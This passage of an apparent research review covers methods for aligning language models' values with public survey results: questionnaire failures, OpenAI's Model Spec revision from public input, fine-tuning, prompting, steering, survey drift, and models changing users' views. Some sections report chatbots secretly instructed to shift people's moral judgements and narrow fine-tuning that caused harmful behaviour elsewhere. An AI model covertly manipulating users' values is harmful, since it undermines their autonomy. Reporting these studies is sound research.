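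Andersen and Dichas found more basic failures when they gave the Norwegian Moral Foundations Questionnaire to six models. One model almost always answered 1 until they added the Norwegian word for "Answer:" to the end of the prompt. Three of the six failed the questionnaire's two attention checks, and one of these gave the same digit to most items. Yet the three models' average scores were close to the Norwegian public's, so a developer who looked only at averages would have concluded that they needed the least adjustment. Another model, Qwen3-8B, had a 99 per cent chance of passing the checks with the normal numbering but only about 30 per cent when the researchers reversed it, so it was apparently responding to the digits rather than to their meanings.

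### How far models are from the public

*Do LLMs Have Values?* is the largest comparison so far, covering 106 models and about 95,000 respondents to the latest wave of the World Values Survey. The researchers asked each model 242 survey questions in each of 625 invented situations, or about 150,000 queries per model. The situations combined four kinds of pressure (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy), each at five levels. They then marked whether each question counted for or against each of Schwartz's ten values, or had no bearing on it, and added up the answers.

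The models clustered in a narrow region, mostly outside the range of national populations. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart on the study's measure, and most models were further than that from their closest country. About 92 per cent of the squared distance came from a difference in average values, and the rest from a difference in how much the answers varied. Of 21 models the researchers examined in detail, 11 gave less varied answers than any country's population.

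The researchers also sorted the human respondents into five types. Nine of the 12 models they class as closed-source were closest to the rarest type, which made up about a tenth of respondents and scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction. The researchers suggest that training rewards the preferences people describe most positively, which would move models towards an extreme and away from the typical person.

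These distances probably overstate how much a developer would need to correct. The models answered in hundreds of invented situations, many of them stressful, while the people answered once, in their own lives. The World Values Survey also wasn't designed to measure Schwartz's ten values, so the results depend on how the researchers scored its questions for those values. A developer should therefore give the model the same questions the public answered, in the same form, and treat the gap as real only if it persists when the wording and numbering change.

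### Editing the behaviour document

One way to close a gap is to change the written principles without changing the training method. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed how its models behaved. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later OpenAI study that collected public input and used it to change the Model Spec.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot for which the best reply is a matter of opinion, rather than commenting on the Spec itself. Each request came with four replies. OpenAI had generated three to represent different views of how to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the replies, explained their ranking,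 scored a list of criteria and added criteria of their own.

To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI built a Model Spec Ranker, a language model that reads the Spec and ranks the same four replies by how well they follow it. People agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time when it used GPT-5 Thinking. If that figure counts pairs of replies, a typical participant and the ranker disagreed on about one of the six pairs, whereas random rankings would disagree on three on average. Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

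The 80 per cent agreement depends on the ranker as well as the Spec. One of its rules is that the model should generally fulfil requests from across the spectrum of opinion, and OpenAI acknowledges that this rule could justify several different rankings. The ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably also influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training, in which case the written rules are further from public opinion than the figure suggests.

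OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new wording. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec. The ranker then applied the revised text, and OpenAI kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. Showing the reasoning model many conversations at once or one at a time made little difference. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a reasoning model judged whether participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or were unrelated to it. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. This second version would be impractical with a million participants, because no researcher could read all their explanations.

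The automated version rewards wording that changes the ranker's behaviour, but another model might interpret the same words differently, and a larger sample would not fix this. It could also produce a rule that fits only the requests in the study. A developer should test each proposal with a second ranker, on requests not used to draft it.

Staff then reviewed the proposals and made the final decision. According to the blog of OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, one change they adopted clarified that the general persuasive political content the Spec already allowed means content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update survey input from 1,000 global participants* reports two preferences that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular groups, but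 OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass individual targeting. Participants also supported erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI put this off pending more research and product work.

The refusal over political targeting is easy to defend because participants judged single conversations, where a tailored message looks harmless, and had no reason to think about millions of such messages before an election. OpenAI acknowledges that the study did not ask people to weigh one principle against another. Still, under this arrangement the public has influence only where the company's staff agree. OpenAI also says that changes to rules with higher authority are less likely to succeed, so public input mostly affects the defaults.

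The study has other limits that matter to a developer who wants to copy its method. OpenAI chose the requests, which shaped what people could object to. The participants were varied but did not represent any population, and the study concentrated on the preferences they shared, leaving their disagreements for later work. Nobody asked participants afterward whether the final wording expressed what they had meant. A developer could check this with little effort by showing people the old rule, the new rule and a reply based on each, and asking which they prefer.

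Changing the document alone does not change the model. In March 2026, OpenAI said that its production models did not fully follow its Model Spec. Training can lag behind a revision or conflict with it, and no training covers every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. A developer who edits a document after a survey needs a similar test for every rule that changed.

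### Fine-tuning on survey answers

A developer can also train the model directly on answers to a questionnaire. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* tested this on three small open models in four steps.

1. *Write the questions.* The researchers combined their 594 value descriptions with several wordings of the instructions, which gave 16,000 survey questions. Each asked for a rating from 1 to 6.
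2. *Record the baseline.* The original model rated each description under every wording, and its most common rating became the baseline.
3. *Lower one value.* For one value, such as security, the researchers replaced every rating with 1. They left the ratings for the other nine values at the baseline.
4. *Train.* They trained a small set of additional weights on these questions and ratings, with a separate set for each value. They also trained a control version on the unchanged ratings, so that any difference between the two versions would come from the lowered value.

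On descriptions the models had not seen in training, ratings for the chosen value fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points, while ratings for the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6 points. The models had therefore learned something about the value, not just the sentences used in training.

The more important test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the writer. GPT-4o labelled each post with the main value at stake and the expected change in the verdict. Two people checked 290 of these labels and mostly found them reasonable.

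The researchers scored each model by how far its probabilities moved in the expected direction:

gain = change in expected verdict − change in opposite verdict + ½ × change in neutral verdict

Suppose a model initially has a 60 per cent chance of siding with the writer, a 10 per cent chance of staying neutral and a 30 per cent chance of blaming the writer. After training, the chances are 50, 12 and 38 per cent. The gain is 8 + 10 + 1, or 19. Each percentage point that moves from one verdict to its opposite counts twice, so a shift of only about nine points can produce a gain of 18.5.

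| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | LLaMA3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Average, weighted by number of posts | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

The averages combine very different results for individual values. Security alone accounts for more than half of Qwen's average, which would be 9.5 without it. All three models rated conformity lower, as intended, but their verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction.

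The wording of the descriptions explains part of this failure. About three quarters of the conformity descriptions contained words such as "follow", "obey" or "rules", while descriptions of most other values more often used words such as "choose" or "support". When the researchers rewrote the conformity descriptions in more active language, the gains became positive in all three models, ranging from 2.0 to 3.6. Rewriting the descriptions of three other values in the language of restraint weakened their effects. This matters in practice for the daughter with a job abroad because Schwartz counts honouring parents as part of conformity, so a developer could change how a model rates such statements without changing what it tells her.

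Fine-tuning on ratings had a larger effect than two alternatives that used the same data. Direct preference optimisation trains a model to favour one reply in a pair over the other, and its average gains ranged from −3.6 to 1.1. Activation steering produced gains between −0.8 and 1.2. Both methods needed a statement opposing each value, which the researchers had a language model write. Better pairs or more careful tuning might have improved the results, so the comparison mainly supports fine-tuning on ratings when a developer has little data.

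None of these experiments matched a model to a population. The main ones set one value's ratings to 1, the bottom of the scale, which no public is likely to ask for. A real update might lower one average from 5.2 to 4.7 and raise two others slightly, all in the same model. Setting a value's ratings to 6 produced much smaller gains in the intended direction (0.6, 3.6 and 2.1), probably because the models already rated most values highly. A developer could replace the 1 with the public's average rating and keep the rest of the procedure, but these experiments do not show whether a half-point change in ratings would visibly change the model's advice.

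### Matching the spread of answers

A developer who wants the model to reproduce the whole distribution of answers can train on the share of people who gave each one. The gap to close is then

gap = Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the share of the public that gave an answer and *q* is the model's probability of giving it. If 50 per cent of people agree with a statement, 20 per cent are unsure and 30 per cent disagree, while the model's probabilities are 90, 5 and 5 per cent, the gap is 0.75 bits. It reaches zero only when the two sets of figures are identical. The developer doesn't need a special procedure, because training on the individual answers (500 people who agree, 200 who are unsure and 300 who disagree) pushes the model towards the same shares. The developer can apply the survey weights at this stage too.

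A model can match the public's answers to each question without reproducing the links between them. Suppose half the public thinks both that children owe their parents care and that people should obey the law, and the other half rejects both statements. A model that independently agrees with each statement half the time matches both results. But in half of its runs it accepts one statement and rejects the other, which nobody in that public does. Libovický's comparison of answer patterns would detect this mismatch, but the gap formula would not.

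The prompt used in training also determines what the model learns. If every example begins "How would an American adult answer?", the model learns to forecast American opinion, and its advice to the daughter may stay the same. A model trained this way could help plan a survey, subject to the same cautions as synthetic respondents. If the examples leave out that question, the model's own answers change, but it may give different users opposite advice at random.

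Survey answers may also contain too little information to train a model well. Libovický cites Adilazuarda and colleagues, who found that training on the World Values Survey made a model's portrayals of different cultures more alike and damaged its factual knowledge. Developers who try this should therefore test factual knowledge as well as values, and check each country's answers separately.

### Prompts and activation steering

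Prompting takes fewer resources than any other way to shift a model's answers, and it is the easiest to undo. Andersen and Dichas told their models to answer as an adult Norwegian whom a survey company had picked at random. The prompt described someone who grew up in a Nordic welfare society and had a moderate moral outlook typical of Norwegians, but it gave no survey results.

They measured distance from the Norwegian public in a way that allows for how much people differ. For a single foundation, the measure is the number of standard deviations between the model's score and the public's average, squared. One model, Gemma 4, scored 33.0 for care against a Norwegian average of 26.7. With a standard deviation of 4.2, that is 1.5 standard deviations, or 2.25 after squaring. For all five foundations together, the formula is

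*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

where *x* is the list of the model's scores, *μ* is the list of the public's averages, and Σ records how people's scores vary together. Since people who score high on care also tend to score high on fairness, a model that is high on both incurs a smaller penalty than one that is high on care and low on fairness.

The prompt reduced this distance by 44 per cent for Gemma 4, 62 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 77 per cent for Qwen3-8B, which is a large effect for a few sentences. But Andersen and Dichas wrote the prompt with this sample in mind and did not test it on another. They also told the model to imitate a survey respondent, and a chatbot that can answer a questionnaire like a typical Norwegian won't necessarily advise users as Norwegians would want.

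Prompts that only name a country are less dependable. Münker gave the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire to six models under 19 cultural labels and found that their answers generally understated the differences between cultures. The label made a statistically significant difference on only 2 of the 36 items for Mistral 7B, but on 34 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Larger models were not reliably better; the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 was further from the human answers than the 7-billion one.

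*Do LLMs Have Values?* proposes choosing, for each value, the method that works with the fewest resources: first a prompt, then asking the model to reason before it answers, then fine-tuning, and as a last resort retraining from scratch. The researchers measured how far each method moved two small models and used the results to predict which method each value would need. On a second dataset, 14 of the 20 predictions were right. However, a prompt was enough in 17 of the 20 cases, so always predicting "prompt" would have been more accurate. The results support trying a prompt first more than they support the system for predicting when a prompt will fail. Tradition was the hardest value to change, and in one of the models neither prompts nor fine-tuning moved it far enough.

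Activation steering gave much worse results on the Norwegian questionnaire. Andersen and Dichas took one sentence expressing loyalty and one expressing betrayal, recorded the model's activations for each, and used the difference as a vector. Adding this vector raised Gemma's loyalty score by 5.7 points, but it also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. In two Qwen models, all five scores became nearly identical. VISTA learns its vectors from thousands of people's answers, so this failure is stronger evidence against using vectors from a single pair of sentences than against steering in general.

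An update can bring a model closer to the public average without working as intended, so distance alone is an unreliable way to judge it. When the researchers subtracted the loyalty vector from Gemma's activations, which should have pushed it towards betrayal, its loyalty score rose by a point. Yet its distance from the Norwegian average fell from 5.42 to 1.87, mainly because its care and fairness scores, which had been too high, came down.

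### Whether a model acts as it answers

Users rarely ask a chatbot to rate a statement from 1 to 6, so updating a model to match a survey is useful only if the change carries over to the advice it gives. Libovický notes that surveys rely on some relation between people's answers and their behavior, and that this relation isn't guaranteed for language models.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values models express in short and long answers. They gave models from five families 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. Each model first chose between two actions, and the researchers inferred from its choices which of 301 values it seemed to favour. It then wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same dilemma, starting with those that reflected its most preferred values, and the researchers inferred its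 priorities from the order. The two sets of priorities were only weakly correlated. The priorities inferred from long answers also varied with the number of arguments. Further training to follow instructions and human preferences improved consistency only modestly.

Part of the mismatch may come from the researchers' use of two different ways to estimate values. The models were also small, and newer systems have overtaken them. But a developer who measured only these models' short answers would have learned little about what the models emphasise in long ones.

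Details of the situation also affect models' moral judgments. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then changed one detail by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims members of the user's family. Most of the resulting shifts made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

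In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people's verdicts also shifted. A family connection had the largest effect, at 12 points, and spelling out the benefits had the smallest, at 8, whereas the benefits had the largest effect on most models. Agreement on the original dilemmas also didn't reliably predict agreement about what should change a verdict. GPT-4o-mini matched people on 65 per cent of the original dilemmas, but its shifts for family members correlated with theirs at only 0.28. An older model, OpenHermes, matched people on only 35 per cent, yet its shifts in response to vivid suffering correlated with theirs at 0.61. With so few dilemmas, correlations below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, so the ranking of models is uncertain. Still, the difference in what moves models and people is relevant to the daughter's question, which is about a family relationship.

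The fine-tuning experiments give the best evidence that survey training can carry over to behaviour. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* tested the models on the Reddit verdicts and in text-based games where players win points for reaching goals. Training the models to value achievement less reduced all three models' scores. Training them to value power less had mixed effects, perhaps because the training statements described legitimate influence and reputation, while the games recorded ruthless pursuit of power. Training seems to carry over best when the survey statements describe the same kind of conduct as the test. The tests offered a fixed set of choices, so they do not show how training affects the advice a model writes freely.

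A developer could test this. Before the update, members of the public would read several hundred conversations about family duty and choose between possible replies. The developer would then run the same conversations through the updated model and a control version trained on unchanged ratings. People who don't know which model wrote each reply would record whether it reminds the user of a duty. If the control did so in 30 per cent of 400 conversations and the updated model in 38 per cent, the difference of 8 points would exceed its margin of error of about 6.5. The developer could then check whether the additional reminders appeared in the conversations where the public wanted them, because a model that reminded everyone slightly more often might match the overall figure and still be wrong about most individual cases.

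### Checks before release

The developer needs to test an update on questions that nobody used to design it. Some should be new statements about the values the update was supposed to change, and others should be concrete cases. The developer should also repeat old questions with reversed numbering and with the model reasoning before it answers, because *Do LLMs Have Values?* found that reasoning alone shifts a model's scores on most of the ten values.

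The developer should also check the values that the survey gave no reason to change. Some movement is natural, since a model that gives more weight to tradition will probably also give more to conformity, which is next to it on Schwartz's circle. The developer should decide in advance how much movement is acceptable. In the fine-tuning experiments, ratings for the other values moved by up to 0.6 points on average, which is more than the change a typical survey might justify.

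Safety behaviour can change even when the training data have nothing to do with safety. *Do LLMs Have Values?* cites work by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning on one narrow task led to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. The developer should therefore run the full set of safety tests before and after each update, including tests of the rules that the survey was never allowed to alter. The developer should also test for harm caused by the new value itself. A model trained to give more weight to family duty might urge a user to go back to an abusive parent, and a general test for dangerous requests would not catch that.

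## Keeping the baseline current as people and models change

Suppose 60 per cent of the public say that the daughter with a job abroad should come home to look after her father, and the developer adjusts the model accordingly. A year later, a second survey puts the figure at 54 per cent. The fall could have four causes:

- *Unstable answers.* Some people answer the same question differently on different days.
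- *Real change.* People have changed their minds, or young adults with other views have replaced older ones.
- *A changed survey.* The second survey reached different kinds of people or put its questions differently.
- *The model's influence.* People have picked up a view from talking to the model.

Only real change is a clear reason to adjust the model again.

### How often people contradict themselves

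Boerstler and colleagues measured the stability of moral answers by repeatedly asking the same people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, but based their results on the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Most pairs were random, but six were repeated in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details varied to make the pairs harder to recognise.

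A person's stability on a pair of patients is how often they made their more common choice. Someone who picked the same patient eight times out of ten was 80 per cent stable, and the lowest possible figure is 50 per cent. On pairs with an obvious answer, average stability was at least 99 per cent. On controversial pairs, people departed from their usual choice 10 to 18 per cent of the time, according to Boerstler and colleagues' summary, although the averages for the individual pairs that clearly divided people run from 10 to 14 per cent. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study were consistent on all six pairs.

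In the larger study, people spent longer on the answers that broke with their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair), so carelessness does not seem to explain the instability. The number of differences between the patients had no clear effect. The difficulty of the choice had the strongest link to stability. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail and used the weights to score both patients. The closer the two scores were, the less stable the person's answers tended to be (the gap and stability had a correlation of 0.43). This complicates adaptive questioning, because close calls also reveal the most about how a person weighs one consideration against another.

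The researchers also trained a program on each session's answers and had it predict the choice for every possible pair. Programs trained on two sessions from the same person agreed about 80 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 73 to 75 per cent for programs trained on different people. When the training answers came from a fixed rule, agreement was about 88 per cent, so imperfect training explains some of the disagreement.

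Boerstler and colleagues studied a small group of Americans who had no personal stake in who received a kidney. They also focused on individuals, whereas a population baseline depends on totals.

### What unstable answers do to a total

Random changes of answer cancel out in a total only when opinion is evenly split. Otherwise they pull the result towards 50 per cent. If everyone gives the opposite of their real view with probability *f*, then

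reported share = true share × (1 − *f*) + (1 − true share) × *f*

With *f* at 15 per cent, a true 70 per cent appears as 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15, or 64 per cent.

If *f* stays the same from year to year, it doesn't create a false trend, but it makes a real one look smaller. With *f* at 15 per cent, a fall from 70 to 60 per cent would appear as a fall from 64 to 57. If *f* rises from 15 to 20 per cent because the second sample is less attentive, the measured share drops from 64 to 62 per cent even if opinion hasn't changed.

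A developer can estimate *f* by asking some respondents the same question again two weeks later. Two answers from the same person will differ with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*), which is about 25 per cent when *f* is 15 per cent. The correction is

true share = (reported share − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*)

and gives (0.64 − 0.15)/0.70, or 70 per cent.

The correction assumes that each person has a settled view and sometimes misreports it. Boerstler and colleagues point out that some people may be indifferent between two patients. A person torn between the daughter's career and her father's needs has no settled view to recover. 64 per cent is the better description of a public made up of such people. Asking respondents how sure they are would help tell the two situations apart.

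### Change within a year

Some real changes reverse within months. *Do moral values change with the seasons?* (Hohm, O'Shea and Schaller, 2024) analysed 232,975 American responses to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire from 2011 to 2020. Scores for loyalty, authority and purity were highest in spring and autumn and lowest in summer and winter. The pattern appeared in nine of the ten years. Care and fairness showed no consistent cycle.

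The seasonal effect is tiny for any one person but can show up in a survey average. Hohm and colleagues report a standardised effect of 0.08, or a gap of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation between the high and low points. Comparing two random samples of 1,000 people each can reveal a gap less than half that size. A developer who ran surveys in March and June could therefore report a decline in respect for authority that would have reversed by September.

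The respondents were visitors to a website, and different people took part each week, so the cycle might only reflect who visited when. Hohm and colleagues checked this with another year of data from 24,199 people. Respondents were more often women in spring, and tended to be older and richer in summer and winter. Adjusting for these traits and for politics and religiosity made the cycle clearer. Canada and Australia had similar cycles, but British scores dipped only in summer.

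In *Seasonal cycles in basic human values*, Bazaz, Hohm and Schaller (2026) looked for the same thing in the answers of 31,981 Americans to Schwartz's older list of abstract values. Four of the ten values had cycles that held up in every check. Conformity was highest in February and March, achievement and power in January, and benevolence in April and October. Bazaz and colleagues could not adjust for differences between the people who answered at different times of year, so their evidence is weaker. A developer can keep seasonal cycles from distorting comparisons between waves, at no extra cost, by running every wave in the same weeks of the year.

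### Change over generations

A population's values can change over decades even if nobody changes their mind, because people die and others grow up. A long series such as the World Values Survey lets researchers separate this replacement from changes of mind if they know each respondent's birth year. For example, if two surveys 20 years apart ask whether grown children must care for their parents, researchers can compare the answers of people born in the same years.

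| Generation | Share of adults, first survey | Agree, first survey | Share of adults, second survey | Agree, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 50% | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| Younger | 50% | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Not yet adult at the first survey | – | – | 30% | 50% |

Agreement falls from 70 to 57.5 per cent. If nobody in the two original generations had changed their mind, it would have fallen to 61 per cent (0.2 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 50). Generational replacement therefore accounts for 9 points of the fall, and changes of mind account for the other 3.5.

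Population replacement is too slow to explain sudden changes in survey results. If 2 per cent of adults are replaced each year, and the newcomers are 30 points less likely to agree than the people who have died, overall agreement falls by only 0.6 points a year, so replacement alone could not explain a fall from 60 to 54 per cent in 12 months.

The 3.5 points in the split are a net figure, so people who switched in opposite directions cancel out. People may also see family duty differently once their own parents need help. Two surveys cannot separate this effect of ageing from a wider change in society, because everyone alive at both has aged by 20 years. Surveying the same people both times would show whose answers changed, but if *f* is 15 per cent, a quarter of respondents will give a different answer the second time even when nobody has changed their mind.

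### What a second survey can detect

To count as evidence of change, the gap between two surveys has to be larger than chance would usually produce. For simple random samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the threshold is

smallest detectable gap = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₁ + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₂)

When results are near 50 per cent, two samples of 1,000 people each can detect only differences above about 4.4 percentage points. With 52,000 people in each sample, the threshold falls to about 0.6 points. Weighting the responses raises these thresholds. Anthropic plans to repeat its Anthropic Public Record survey. If later waves have the same 0.6-point margin of error as the first, comparing two waves would detect differences above about 0.85 points.

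A developer who uses these thresholds can miss real changes and get false alarms. If opinion moved by exactly 4.4 points, two samples of 1,000 would miss the change half the time, because chance narrows the observed gap as often as it widens it. The shift would have to be about 6.3 points for the samples to detect it four times out of five. A developer who compares 20 items between waves should also expect one to cross the threshold even if opinion hasn't changed on any of them.

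Surveying the same people twice makes the comparison more precise because lasting differences between individuals cancel out. If the correlation between their first and second answers is *r*, the threshold is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). On an evenly split question where nobody changes their mind but everyone misreports 15 per cent of the time, *r* is 0.49, and the threshold for 1,000 people falls from 4.4 to 3.1 points.

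Surveying the same people again has drawbacks too. Some drop out, and taking the survey may change how the rest answer next time. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, cite earlier evidence that asking people to reflect on their values can change the priorities they report. A sensible design would bring back half of the previous sample and recruit an equal number of new people. If the two groups gave different answers, the developer would know that dropping out or repeated questioning had affected the result.

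### How far to move the baseline

The developer now has an old estimate and a new one, both uncertain. A standard rule weighs them by their variances, which are the squares of their standard errors:

weight on the new result = old variance / (old variance + new variance)

updated estimate = old estimate + weight × (new result − old estimate)

Suppose the old result of 60 per cent has a standard error of 1.5 points and the new result of 54 per cent has a standard error of 2 points. The variances are 2.25 and 4, so the new result gets a weight of 2.25/6.25, or 0.36, and the updated estimate is 57.8 per cent.

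This calculation assumes that opinion has not changed and that the two surveys measured the same thing. If opinion may have drifted, the old estimate is less informative than its standard error suggests. To allow for this, the developer adds the square of the typical drift to the old variance. If the typical drift is 3 points, the old variance rises from 2.25 to 2.25 + 9 = 11.25.

| Drift allowed | Weight on the new result | Updated estimate | Its standard error |
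|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 57.8% | 1.2 points |
| 3 points | 0.74 | 55.6% | 1.7 points |

Assuming no drift gives a smaller standard error, but the assumption is hard to defend here. Chance alone would produce a six-point gap between these two surveys less than 2 per cent of the time.

The choice of drift moves the baseline by more than two points, so it matters who makes it. A developer who likes the model as it is has a reason to assume that opinion hardly moves. Past waves can limit that freedom, since they show how much results usually change beyond sampling error:

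drift² = average squared change between waves − sampling variance of the two results

If the squared change has averaged 15.25 and the sampling variances add up to 6.25, the estimated drift is √(15.25 − 6.25), or 3 points. A new series has no past changes to average, so the developer could publish a drift figure before collecting any answers, preferably one chosen by an outside panel.

The amount of drift allowed also determines how responsive the baseline will be years later. With no drift and equally precise waves, each new wave gets less weight than the one before, and the eleventh gets only 9 per cent. With a drift of 3 points and a standard error of 2, the weight on each new wave settles at 75 per cent.

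Slow updating protects users from temporary reactions. If a scandal about care homes breaks a week before the survey, many people may say that the daughter should come home, then change their minds by spring. Slow updating also reduces what an organised campaign can gain by flooding a single survey wave, and it keeps the developer from retraining the model, and risking side effects, in response to noise. Fast updating matters when the public really has changed its mind, because an outdated model will keep giving millions of people advice that most of them have rejected.

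The developer could publish a new baseline after every survey wave but retrain the model only when two consecutive waves show a shift in the same direction. This would delay a justified change by one wave, which seems acceptable for most values, since a person's broad priorities usually change slowly.

### When the survey itself changes

Small changes to a questionnaire can make people's values appear to change. Rahman and colleagues divided Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire into three parts, each with one item for each of the 19 narrow values, and had 100 people answer all three. Scores on each part correlated strongly with scores on the full questionnaire (0.88 to 0.97), but average scores on some of the broader values differed between parts by up to 0.37 points on the six-point scale. A developer who used one part this year and another next year could mistake that difference for a cultural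 shift. Rahman and colleagues avoided this mistake by balancing the order of the parts across participants and adjusting for the differences.

Replacing an AI interviewer creates a larger break, because the new model may ask different follow-up questions and sort the replies differently. If 40 per cent of people mention duty to the old model and 50 per cent mention it to the new one a year later, the developer cannot tell how much of the rise came from a change in the public's views.

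Overlapping survey waves separate changes in opinion from the effect of changing the AI interviewer. During the year of the change, the developer randomly assigns some people to the old interviewer and others to the new one. Suppose 40 per cent of people mentioned duty in the previous wave, and this year 43 per cent mention it to the old interviewer and 50 per cent to the new one. Opinion has then risen by 3 points, and the change of interviewer has added 7. The developer subtracts 7 points from later results to continue the old series, or adds 7 to earlier results to start a new series.

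The correction's margin of error is about 6 points with 500 people in each group, nearly as large as the correction itself, and about 3 points with 2,000. These errors build up, so after four replacements with 2,000 people per group, the combined correction from the first wave to the latest would again have a margin of about 6 points. The new model may also affect some groups or languages more than others, and a single correction would hide those differences.

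An overlap is possible only while the old model is still available. A developer that interviews people with its own model can keep a frozen copy. Researchers who depend on another company's service may lose access, so a model whose files they can store is safer. Researchers should also keep the transcripts and have the new model re-sort the old ones, which would show whether a break in the results comes from the interviewing or the sorting. Fixed core questions with tick-box answers don't need an interviewer, so they provide the most reliable link between distant waves.

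The same method works when the developer changes panel companies. For one wave, both panels should answer the same questions in the same weeks.

### How models change the people they talk to

Experiments show that conversations with a model can shift people's moral judgements, so the public opinion measured by a survey may not be independent of the model the survey is used to guide.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave one version of GPT-4o principles based on moral rules and another version principles based on outcomes. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the two versions a week later, and judged them alone again after two more weeks. Right after the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based version leaned more towards rules than the other group by 0.90 standard deviations,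 and less towards outcomes by 0.98. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment, the effects extended to people's opinions of public policies.

The first experiment had no group that discussed the dilemmas with a neutral model. It also used the same 20 dilemmas throughout, so some people may have remembered arguments about particular cases rather than adopted a principle.

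*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did include neutral conversations. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with one that avoided moral topics. When the first chatbot argued for a stricter view, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 after two weeks. Neutral conversations had no significant effect. People found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they apparently did not notice the manipulation.

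The persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where unstable answers tend to move anyway. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this tendency as the explanation, but randomizing the direction of the push would have been more convincing.

Rahman and colleagues' main experiment is closer to everyday use, since developers do not normally tell a chatbot to convert its users. They asked 200 Americans to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. One dilemma came from a 23-year-old who provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability and had signed a lease two hours away. Before writing about their second dilemma, 150 participants spent up to ten minutes discussing it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything, and named no values in the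 instructions. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary.

Compared with the readers, people who had chatted gave more weight to personal goals and less to their obligations to others, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale. The shift was similar for all three models and had almost vanished by the next task, in a session that typically lasted under half an hour.

A ten-minute neutral chat therefore seems to have little lasting effect, though it could still distort a survey taken immediately afterwards, including one that follows an AI interview. Nobody in these experiments talked to the same model every day for a year. The effect of long use could be larger because of repetition, or smaller because people also hear from friends, family and the news.

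### The lock-in hypothesis

If a model influences the public's views and its developer then adjusts the model to match them, the model and the public may reinforce each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could reduce the variety of people's views and entrench false or harmful beliefs.

Their mathematical model has one AI system and a number of users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round, every user makes a noisy measurement of their own and tells the AI what they now believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. The users treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI themselves, so they count their own opinions twice. Whether this matters depends on trust:

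number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI

The group eventually finds the right answer if the product is 1 or less, but becomes increasingly confident in a wrong one if it is greater than 1. With 100 users, a trust of just over 0.1 in both directions is enough to push the product above 1, where a trust of 1 would mean trusting another's belief as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues add that trust probably shrinks as groups grow, so having millions of users would not automatically push the product above 1.

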